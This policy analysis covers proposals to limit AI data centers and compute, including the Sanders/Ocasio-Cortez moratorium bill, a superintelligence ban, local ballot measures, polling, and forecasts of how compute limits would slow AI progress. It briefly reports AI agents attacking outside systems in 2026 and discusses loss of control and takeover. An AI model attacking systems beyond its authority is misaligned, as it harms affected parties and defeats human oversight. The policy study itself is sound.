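On November 12, 2026, the website Resilience published *Beyond a moratorium*, in which Kirsten Stade introduces a proposed law called the Limits to AI Act. The article first appeared with the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), an American group that wants an economy of stable size, small enough for nature to support. Stade presents the Act as a way to limit two dangers. One is that AI could develop beyond human control, which many people came to fear when a swarm of agents attacked outside systems in 2026. The other is the harm that data centers already do by using energy and water and by creating air and noise pollution.

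Stade's main evidence about infrastructure is how much data centers have grown. The largest data center in 2010, a single building in Chicago, could draw 0.1 gigawatts. Some sites can now draw 2 gigawatts, as much power as 1.6 million homes use, and Nvidia has announced plans for a site of about 10 gigawatts. If it ran at full power all year, that site would use about 88 terawatt-hours, more than a sixth of what all the world's data centers used in 2025.

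The title of Stade's article refers to the moratorium proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez. Stade credits Sanders's bill with recognizing that data centers are dangerous in themselves. But the moratorium would end once Congress had passed a list of safeguards. From a steady-state point of view, the problem is size, and if data centers put too great a load on rivers, grids and the atmosphere, building them three years later won't reduce that load. The difference between a temporary pause and a lasting limit may be smaller in practice, because one of the safeguards is protection against environmental harm, and a strict version of that rule could work as a lasting limit.

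The economist Herman Daly, who did the most to develop steady-state economics, proposed a general way to enforce lasting limits. A government would set a yearly total for the use of a resource, auction permits up to that total and let the holders trade them. Permits for data centers could cover their electricity or water. The total would have to be low enough to restrict use, but that would make permits expensive, and the richest AI companies could best afford them. An ecological limit could therefore concentrate the industry in even fewer companies unless the government also restricted how many permits each could hold.

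### Who decides and who pays

Critics of corporate power start from that concentration. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders objects to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that the pursuit of scale was a choice and that it left a few large companies in control of the market. Very few others could afford so many chips. The institute also thinks the industry measures progress by tests that suit its own interests.

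Developers had a technical reason to choose scale, since it reliably gave them better models. The institute's argument is consistent with this, because a method can work well technically and still give too much power to whoever can pay for it.

Local governments often subsidize data centers. Crook County, Oregon, where Meta and Apple have data centers, gave up $29 million in 2024 through property tax exemptions for corporations, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. Meta had donated about $2 million to the county's schools over the previous decade. The institute also says that data center operators use their bargaining power to get favorable deals from utilities, and that data centers crowd more sustainable industries off the grid.

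Thorne and colleagues give European examples of this crowding out. In the Netherlands, a large data center got priority access to the grid, and builders could not build needed housing or 50 schools and daycare centers. In Marseille, the growth of data centers stopped the port from electrifying, so its ferries still burn fossil fuels. Irish data centers used 23% of the country's electricity in 2025, more than all its urban homes, but employ only 0.1% of its workers. They also added an average of €360 to each household's electricity bills between 2015 and 2023. That is roughly €40 a year, a modest sum for most families, but households had not chosen the data centers they were paying for.

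Communities can object that they never consented to data centers even where the burdens are small. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* says companies have moved into communities across the United States "with little public discussion or debate". The environmental group Food & Water Watch was the first national organization to call for a national moratorium, and more than 500 organizations have joined the call. European campaigners held days of action for a moratorium in November, as Godfrey (2026) describes in *Stop Dirty Data Centres*.

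In *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, the AI Now Institute asks Congress to leave permit decisions to state and local governments. But a company that one county turns away can go to the next, and the institute also wants federal rules to stop companies from searching for the weakest regulation. Local consent gives residents a say about their own town but can't settle how many data centers the country should have.

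Michael Kwet, whose book *Digital Degrowth* links the technology industry to colonialism and ecological damage, thinks even a national moratorium misses the main problem. In Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?*, he argues that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill leaves AI under corporate ownership and tries to restrain the owners. A later government could remove the restraints, and the tools for surveillance would still be there. Workers would have to keep fighting for a share of the gains. He also criticizes the bill for not addressing American dominance of the world's digital economy. Kwet proposes collective ownership instead. He thinks people who owned the technology together as equals would be unlikely to spy on themselves, though a majority that controlled it could still use it against a minority.

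### Shares, clean power and the benefits of growth

Opponents can point out that data centers use a small share of the world's electricity. Based on the IEA totals in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, that share was just under 2% in 2025 and will be about 3% in 2030. Data centers account for only about 9% of the growth in demand between those years. Industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning contribute more. A degrowth plan for the whole economy would therefore have larger targets than AI.

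Forecasts have also been too high before. In a statement on the website of EPIC, an American privacy group, a coalition demanded that AI stay within planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which human activity could destabilize the Earth's natural systems, and warned that data centers could use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026. The IEA now expects them to reach that level in 2030. Shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections are already slowing construction.

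Data centers' share of electricity use can be much higher than the world average in the places where companies build them, as the Irish figure shows. Kneese and Strubell (2025) cite a projection that data centers could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028. They will also cause about half the growth in American electricity demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). But emissions affect the climate worldwide, so the small global share is a fairer measure of data centers' effect on it.

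Clean power is a stronger reply. WAM's *IEA* (2026) reports that the IEA expects renewables and nuclear power to supply half the world's electricity by 2030, up from 42%, and emissions from power generation to stay roughly flat. But emissions have to fall to stop further warming, and a solar farm that supplies a new data center can't also replace a coal plant. The Trump administration has pushed to delay coal plant closures because of data center demand. The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Expansion of the Fossil Fuel Industry for AI Data Centers* asks federal policymakers to stop the industry from expanding fossil fuel use. Such a rule would answer much of the climate objection without capping AI, although construction would probably slow until enough clean power was available.

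Omaar and Pasricha (2026), in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, object to limits on scale more generally. They write for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, and think governments too often respond to how much AI companies deploy instead of how that deployment affects wider systems. By this reasoning, a government worried about water should regulate water use. Degrowth writers would answer that rules for each site don't limit total use, so a thousand efficient data centers could still drain a river.

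Other opponents stress what people gain. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) argues that AI companies make money only by offering customers something worth more than its price, and that almost every American with a retirement account owns shares in the companies behind the boom. Tax revenue from data centers helped Loudoun County, Virginia, cut its car tax. The contrast with Crook County suggests that a community's gain depends heavily on the tax deal its officials make.

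In Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, the economics writer Noah Smith calls data center construction the main source of American economic growth and warns that bans would put many people out of work and reduce their retirement savings. But he also thinks limiting the physical resources devoted to AI would be good in the long run. A limit that tightened gradually would fit both of his views better than a sudden ban. Degrowth writers accept that shrinking an industry hurts the people who depend on it, and many propose shorter working hours and guaranteed public jobs. These would themselves be large reforms, and no country has tried them together on the scale a planned contraction would need.

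### Common ground with the safety camps

Safety campaigners and degrowth advocates both see the scale of AI computing itself as the problem. Safety campaigners worry about how many copies of a dangerous model the installed chips could run, while degrowth advocates worry about the power plants that supply those chips.

Supporters of each case also distrust the pursuit of growth. In *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026), the steady-state writer Dave Rollo takes the risk of extinction seriously and blames the industry's recklessness on the pursuit of trillions of dollars in returns. Some post-growth researchers likewise argue that advanced AI would be more dangerous in an economy that aims at endless growth than in one that aims at enough for everyone. This argument is plausible where profit drives companies to hurry, but it explains less about military rivalry, which could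 push governments to build dangerous AI even in a steady-state economy. In *AI First*, Yau, Haugen and colleagues take the boom as proof of how fast infrastructure can expand when governments and investors want the same thing, an alliance that also worries safety campaigners.

Restricting the supply of chips would serve both groups, despite their different fears, because there would be no new data centers without new chips. *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race is disastrous*, an opinion piece, lists ecological collapse among the dangers, alongside bioweapons and uncontrolled AI. It suggests that the European Union could force a slowdown by stopping exports of ASML's lithography machines, which are used to make chips.

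### Where the two cases part

A limit designed to serve degrowth can fail to make AI safer, and vice versa. Suppose a government froze data centers' total electricity use. If chips' computing power per watt kept rising by 40% a year and owners replaced their old chips, the same electricity would support more than five times as much compute after five years and 29 times as much after ten. Better AI methods would get still more out of that compute. Degrowth advocates could count the freeze as a success while the compute available for dangerous AI kept growing. A ceiling on training runs could reassure safety researchers while electricity use doubled.

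The conditions for lifting the limits differ as well. Most safety advocates would relax them if researchers showed that more capable AI was safe. Plan A even calls for compute to grow enormously under inspection. Proof of safety would not remove an ecological limit. Cleaner power could justify a higher limit, but a steady-state economist would still want some ceiling, because chips and buildings take materials and land.

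Many critics on the left also doubt that superintelligence is a serious prospect. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics who dismiss warnings of extinction as more industry propaganda, though it calls that response too easy. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. That suspicion is reasonable for companies with huge bills, but it can't explain warnings from researchers who have no stake in those companies.

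The safety camps' proposals could also trouble people who fear concentrated power. MIRI's draft treaty would move many small groups of chips into large inspected sites, and the hardwired pause could give the makers of approved models a monopoly. Both plans would need a kind of public control that Kwet doubts governments can be trusted to maintain.

Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher who is joining Harvard, combines the two cases. In an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he supports a pause although he is relatively unworried about extinction. His main fear is that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public weak and dependent. He would also like to stop research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he fears that its success would give the creators still more power. Most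 safety advocates want a pause to give this research time to succeed.

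## Data center moratoriums and bans in law and at the ballot

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that addresses both the fear of uncontrolled AI and complaints about data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, describes a pause that would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI. Congress has not voted on the bill. State and local governments have moved faster, and in November voters in dozens of communities approved limits on data centers, but most of those limits concern power, water and land rather than uncontrolled AI.

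### The Data Center Moratorium Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines an AI data center by its use or its design. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. AI chips typically need such dense racks and liquid cooling, so an inspector could apply this second test without knowing what the chips were doing. Adjacent buildings with the same owner count as one site, so a company couldn't avoid the definition by splitting a large data center into several small ones.

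Under the bill, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed" while the moratorium lasted. Builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites, and owners could not refit old ones with faster chips. Many moratoriums allow both kinds of work. The bill does not define upgrading, so it is unclear whether an owner could replace a broken chip with a newer model. Companies could keep using all their existing chips, including for training.

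The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that meet eight conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers.
- The public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New data centers don't raise anyone's electricity or utility bills.
- They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment.
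- The communities they affect can approve or reject them.
- They receive no government subsidies.
- They create union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of the new laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so Congress would decide whether it had met the conditions. Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time without meeting them.

Only the product review deals directly with the safety of AI models, and it applies before release. A company might therefore be able to use an unapproved model internally to develop a more capable one, which is the danger that most worries supporters of pacing. The bill also requires the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, energy, emissions, noise, jobs and finances. The reports don't have to include the number of chips or what they are used for, which a safety inspector would most want to know.

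The last part of the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that meet all these conditions, so at first the ban would cover nearly every foreign buyer. Its reach would depend partly on how far the Commerce Department could apply it to chips made in Taiwan that never pass through the United States. If the government could enforce both the export ban and the moratorium, Nvidia would have few places left to sell its AI chips, and the bill could come much closer to halting chip production than its title suggests.

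The bill has made little progress. Sanders introduced it on March 25, and LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists it as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee with no other sponsor. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine co-sponsors, according to the House's record of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an article hostile to the bill, reports that the House version had 20 co-sponsors by November, all Democrats.

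Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Heffernan cites a projection of 54 Democratic senators, with two seats undecided. President Trump, who has said that communities that reject data centers will end up "backwards and poor", could also veto the bill.

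### Bills that target AI models

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence more broadly, to include systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. Today's leading models arguably do that already, so the wording could decide whether the ban covers them.

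According to Heffernan, the bill would also temporarily bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system that had already taken 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or more to train. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, but Grok 4 exceeded the bill's threshold about fiftyfold in 2025. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The president could therefore prolong the pause by staffing the department slowly, or shorten it by having the department quickly write weak rules.

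A further ban covers "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, fund, deploy or possess a system with any of six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that current models can automate research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw some AI that companies already use. Supporters of a halt might welcome that, but it goes much further than banning something nobody has built yet.

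Under the bill, people who recklessly broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters and assets. Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). As of early November, neither house had held a hearing or a vote on it.

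Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support the bill. Amodei wants legislation to slow this activity rather than stop it. His outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts and called again for a ban.

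The SAFE AI Act is closer to the pacing camp's position. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Compute capacity would quadruple in that time if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. The government could also choose not to set limits, so the draft's effect would depend on who was in office.

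### State and local limits

On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to halt large new data centers. Her one-year order covers sites that use 50 megawatts or more, Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports. It exempts projects whose permit applications the state had already accepted as complete. During the halt, officials will study environmental effects and write consistent standards, and the halt will end when the standards are final.

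Maine's legislature had passed a stricter moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. It would have stopped data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). By July, 14 state legislatures had considered bills to restrict data centers (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Oregon has paused some permits.

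Texas could matter more than any of these states, because companies plan to build 25% to 30% of new American capacity there. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had encouraged data center development, paused new connections to the grid during an energy audit. He then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble* quotes her promise to stop all data center approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans.

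Most limits are local. More than 100 communities had moratoriums by March, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* put the number of local bans at more than 300 in November. The article reports that these bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6% of that. This figure may understate the effect, because it excludes any projects that the bans deterred developers from proposing. Still, the bans have not yet slowed the national build-out by much.

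### The November results

Krueger counts 40 of 41 data center measures in the November elections as going against the industry. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms this result for 41 local measures in ten states, with all of them counted. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion*, also found a single exception, in a small North Dakota town. Other trackers list 44 to 47 measures, probably because they group ballot questions differently. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports Ballotpedia's finding that 46 of the 47 measures decided in all of 2026 went in favor of more limits.

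Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the exception, which was hardly a victory for the industry. Voters in Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand residents, declined to require public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

Only some of the opponents' 40 wins were outright bans. Some measures limited power, often to 25 megawatts, or stopped approvals for only 180 days. Others required the consent of local voters. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six communities that banned construction outright, though its headline could mislead readers into thinking whole states had. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Monterey Park, California, had gone further in June, when 88% of voters approved a ban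 that only another vote can lift, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

Ohio had the most measures, and data center opponents won all of them. In Piqua, residents banned data centers and removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports. The group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide vote in 2027 on limiting data centers to 25 megawatts. Projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

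A limit of 25 megawatts would keep out the largest sites but do little for AI safety. A site that size could run about 20,000 H100s, at about 1.2 kilowatts each. At half their peak speed, those chips could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, in about 14 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because of delays at their largest ones. If local limits push companies toward many small sites, inspectors will have more places to watch.

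### Power bills, local building or AI itself

Krueger argues that the November vote was a revolt against AI as well as data centers, and that Americans want a pause on AI development. Polls are better evidence for these claims than the ballot measures, which were only about data centers. But most polls have also been about data centers, including the Gallup survey in McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026) and several described in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

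| Poll (2026) | People asked | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US adults | An AI data center in their area | About 71% opposed | McDowell News |
| Heatmap | US public | Data centers in their community | 75% opposed | The New Republic |
| Pew | US adults | A new data center in their area | About 60% not comfortable | FOX 2 Detroit |
| Ohio Northern University | Ohio adults | Data centers in their community | 55% opposed | FOX 2 Detroit |
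| Quinnipiac | US voters | New data centers in their community | Opposed: 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents, 55% of Republicans | Common Dreams |
| Quinnipiac | US voters | Whether safety or innovation matters more in AI | 79% chose safety | Common Dreams |
| Poll cited by Krueger | Americans | US AI companies pausing alone until Congress acts | 70% of Democrats in favor | Krueger |

Only the last two rows concern AI itself. A preference for safety over innovation is compatible with almost any policy, from light testing to a permanent ban. The question about American companies pausing alone is much closer to Krueger's claim, and he says that most Americans, not just most Democrats, answered yes. But support could change if the question mentioned the pause's cost or length, or the chance that Chinese companies would continue. The answer is therefore good evidence that people are open to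 a pause, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular law.

An exit poll in November found that AI and data centers were at least a major factor for 56% of voters. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll can't show which one mattered to voters. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who campaigned for a federal data center moratorium. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so many of these candidates might have won without supporting one.

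Opponents give mostly local reasons. WVXU's environment reporter heard most about electricity bills, but also about noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret. Slade and colleagues cite a Gallup finding that 72% of respondents named environmental or quality-of-life concerns. Upper Sandusky, Ohio, banned data centers with nearly 77% of the vote. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition there, said she doesn't oppose AI in general.

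The communities that voted were not typical, because people usually organize a ballot measure after a developer has proposed a data center nearby. Slade and colleagues count about 266,000 votes on these measures nationwide, 77% of them for restrictions. By comparison, 55% of Ohio adults in a poll opposed data centers in their own communities.

Opposition to local data centers and support for a pause on AI are therefore both real, but the first doesn't prove the second. If companies paid for their own power plants and kept household bills down, someone worried about electricity prices might stop objecting, but someone who fears superintelligence would not. The Trump administration has already asked companies to promise to cover these costs themselves. That didn't prevent the defeats in November, but voters may not have believed the promise.

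### A moratorium as a safety tool

Companies already have enough chips for many large training runs, and a ban on new data centers would leave those chips running. Supporters can reply that a freeze would at least keep the number of chips from growing, which would cap how many copies of a dangerous model American data centers could run. This is true of the federal bill, which also bans upgrades, but not of a local limit on the size of new sites. Krueger agrees that a moratorium on data centers isn't enough, so he proposes inference-only chips.

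Companies can also build elsewhere. After New York's order, the data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that investment would probably leave the state. Higgins quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who fears that American limits would push construction overseas. Moving a data center from New York to Ohio may keep New Yorkers' power bills down, but it doesn't change the danger from AI. A federal moratorium would prevent moves between states, and the export ban in Sanders's bill is meant to prevent moves abroad.

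Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, doubts that the export ban would hold. He expects supply chains to migrate over time and companies to gather existing chips in other countries. He thinks current conditions are unusually favorable for safety, because several competing companies lead the field, democracies control most of the supply chain, and AI needs so much hardware that governments can track it. If the United States stopped alone, the money and talent could move to places where American voters have no say. A treaty could prevent this, but a single country that refused to join it could become a haven for AI development.

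Leicht worries most about which version of a pause would pass. It would need votes from people who care about jobs, wealth, the environment or the power of technology companies, and these groups have bigger lobbies than people who fear a catastrophe. He expects the coalition to give up the parts that matter most for safety when it has to make concessions. Politicians would also want a victory before the next presidential primaries, and negotiating a treaty takes much longer than passing a ban at home. The text of Sanders's bill partly supports his view, since only one of its eight conditions deals directly with the safety of AI models. But the bill also contains the export ban, which Leicht expects a coalition to drop.

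Leicht also thinks the bill will make it harder to win moderates' support for AI safety. The bill came from the left wing of the Democratic Party, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy for it. Leicht thinks Congress rarely passes ideas that appeal mainly to both parties' populists. Moderates can show they favor growth by condemning the moratorium, and the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours.

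Limits on data centers have turned out to be less partisan than he feared. Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, called for a moratorium and won re-election, and 55% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they opposed new data centers in their communities. But the federal bills remain partisan, since every House co-sponsor of the moratorium and of the superintelligence ban is a Democrat.

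Advocates often defend a bill that can't pass by saying it makes milder proposals look reasonable. Leicht answers that this works only if moderates want a milder version of the same thing, and in the spring he saw none who did. The SAFE AI Act now looks something like a milder version, but that doesn't prove the moratorium bill helped, because the attacks by OpenAI's agents in July gave Congress a separate reason to act.

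Another criticism is that a moratorium controls the wrong thing. Turner Lee and West (2026), in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, want governments to hold the companies accountable. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls moratoriums a tempting shortcut that would probably concentrate wealth further and leave the public with no more say over how AI develops. National Law Review gives some support for the claim about wealth, writing that existing data centers will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

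Leicht would start instead with transparency rules, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would then build a closely supervised market for independent testing and use the testers' findings to write narrow rules. This plan would keep more of AI's benefits, but it assumes there is time to learn before acting.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would answer that their moratorium is a way to get oversight. Companies that want to build again would have a strong reason to accept the laws the bill demands. That pressure could work, because few things matter more to AI companies than new data centers. But it could also produce weak laws, since the companies would lobby for whatever ended the moratorium soonest. The bill's many unrelated conditions add to this risk, because Congress could satisfy the public on electricity bills and settle for a token review of AI products.

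Supporters of a halt also argue that even a limited ban shows that stopping construction is a legitimate choice, which might make a stricter law seem less extreme. Krueger complains that commentators have long treated AI as inevitable, when it is an investment in physical machines that people can decide to stop. The argument is plausible, but officials have so far justified their bans mainly by power, water and land use. People who accept a state's right to protect its grid may not accept a limit on AI research. New York's moratorium will end once the state has finished its environmental standards, and companies could then build large data centers again even if AI were no safer.

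## How much less compute would slow AI progress

A limit on compute gains time for safety work only if it slows AI progress, and estimates of the delay range from about one year to nine. They vary partly because the effect depends on when the limit starts and whether it slows the growth of compute, stops it or takes chips away. The rest of the variation arises because some forecasters think better methods come mainly from experiments that need many chips, while others expect AI agents to find them using the chips already installed.

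### If compute grows more slowly

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at almost the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect growth in the time horizon.

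Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of training methods. A × C is effective compute, so the equation means only that the time horizon depends on effective compute in some way. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

The left side is how fast efficiency rises, and E is experiment compute. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up research more. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Economists use the same kind of equation for research in general, usually with the number of researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use compute instead because they assume a shortage of chips holds research back more than a shortage of labor.

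Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of methods, which varies with E<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>. This rate rises with experiment compute and falls as methods improve. The two effects eventually balance, and methods then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment happens within months when compute is growing fast. If the growth rate of experiment compute then halves, the growth rate of methods eventually halves too. If the growth rate of training compute also halves, so does that of effective compute.

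The last step connects effective compute to the time horizon. Both trends were steady for years, which in this model can happen only if every doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The result is

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

Halving the growth rate in this sense means going from, say, fourfold growth a year to twofold. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so an agent that can do one-hour tasks is between seven and eight doublings away from one-month tasks. Those doublings would take a little over four years at the old rate and almost nine at half the rate.

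Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used similar methods but different amounts of compute. If the model is right, plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, or 95% after also adjusting for how well each developer had balanced model size and training data. The data covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the line flattened somewhat at the top of that range.

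The test supports the first equation but not the second. It held methods fixed, so it can't show whether finding new methods takes a lot of compute, which is the point skeptics of compute limits dispute.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that the slowdown would delay agents that succeed at one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years, because they reach one-month tasks later and so more of their progress falls in the slow period.

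The gap between the two dates is more useful than the dates themselves, because a forecast based on seven-month doublings is already too slow. By mid-2026 the time horizon was doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The forecast also describes a slowdown without government action, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect one. Larger expansions depend on data centers, power plants and chip factories that take years to build, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. Investors also prefer to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next. On these assumptions, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as the trend at the time implied.

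World compute capacity was still growing 2.6-fold a year in November 2026, so the expected slowdown hasn't clearly begun. If growth does slow, a legal limit will add less delay than a comparison with today's growth suggests.

### Stopping growth early or late

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, has a more detailed model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model starts from METR's time horizon and forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding. It then forecasts when AI will match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Finally, it estimates how fast such an AI could improve itself. The compute available for experiments matters at every stage, because faster coding helps less and less once researchers are waiting for chips.

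In spring 2026 the group modeled stopping the growth of both training and experiment compute at different dates, using Daniel Kokotajlo's preferred settings. The last column of the table shows the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. In this model, that period starts when AI can do all the coding.

| Compute growth | Full automation of coding | Length of takeoff |
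|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

A stop in 2027 delays full automation of coding by nine years, and one in 2029 by only about a year. The delays differ mainly because companies keep the chips they already have. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, they will have nearly seven times as many chips in 2029 as in 2027.

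The other reason is that research slows gradually after growth stops. Researchers keep the compute they already have, and fall behind only as the chips they would have received fail to arrive and the easier ideas run out. Suppose better methods are raising efficiency threefold a year and, for simplicity, that β is 1. With a fixed amount of experiment compute, efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount every year. After one year it has risen 2.1-fold instead of threefold, which is a small loss, but after five years it has risen 6.5-fold instead of 243-fold. In the 2029 case, coding was only 1.2 years from full automation, so the loss had little time to build up.

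In the early case, the group assumes that ten times as much experiment compute would make research about 2.5 times as productive. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year, and the group expects this to slow to twofold by 2030. Growth at these rates would add roughly 30 to 55% to research effort each year. A growing staff adds another 10 to 20%, so compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort.

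If computing power stopped growing, AI methods would eventually improve at about 30% of their normal speed, though they would average about half that normal speed over the first dozen years. Training compute would also stop growing, which would cut the remaining pace of progress by about half. Progress toward automated coding would then run at roughly a quarter of its normal speed, so what would have taken three years would take twelve.

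For safety, the last column of the table may matter more than the dates. Even the late stop makes takeoff three times as long, which pushes superintelligence from 2031 to about 2035. Those extra years would come when AI is good enough to help with safety research, the period that Carlsmith considers the most valuable. A limit could therefore be worthwhile even if it comes too late to delay automated coding.

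The run also assumed that full automation of coding was more than three years away at the start of 2027. Kokotajlo's more recent median forecast is that AI will be able to do all of AI research, a harder task, by the end of 2028. If he is right, a stop in January 2027 would come much closer to full automation of coding than in the run, and the delay would probably be between one and nine years.

The group admits that all these dates depend on settings that are partly guesswork. In 2025, its improvements to the model moved its median date for automated coding by three to five years, and little of the change was due to new data. The difference between stopping early and stopping late is more reliable than the dates because it follows from the arithmetic of stocks and growth.

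### If companies lose chips they already have

Taking chips away affects research at once. Another 2026 estimate, also made with the AI Futures Model, is for a company that loses 90% of its research compute, with the loss spread equally across experiments, AI agents that do research and final training runs. The median result is that takeoff becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8, or about five times slower if the cut comes two years before coding is fully automated.

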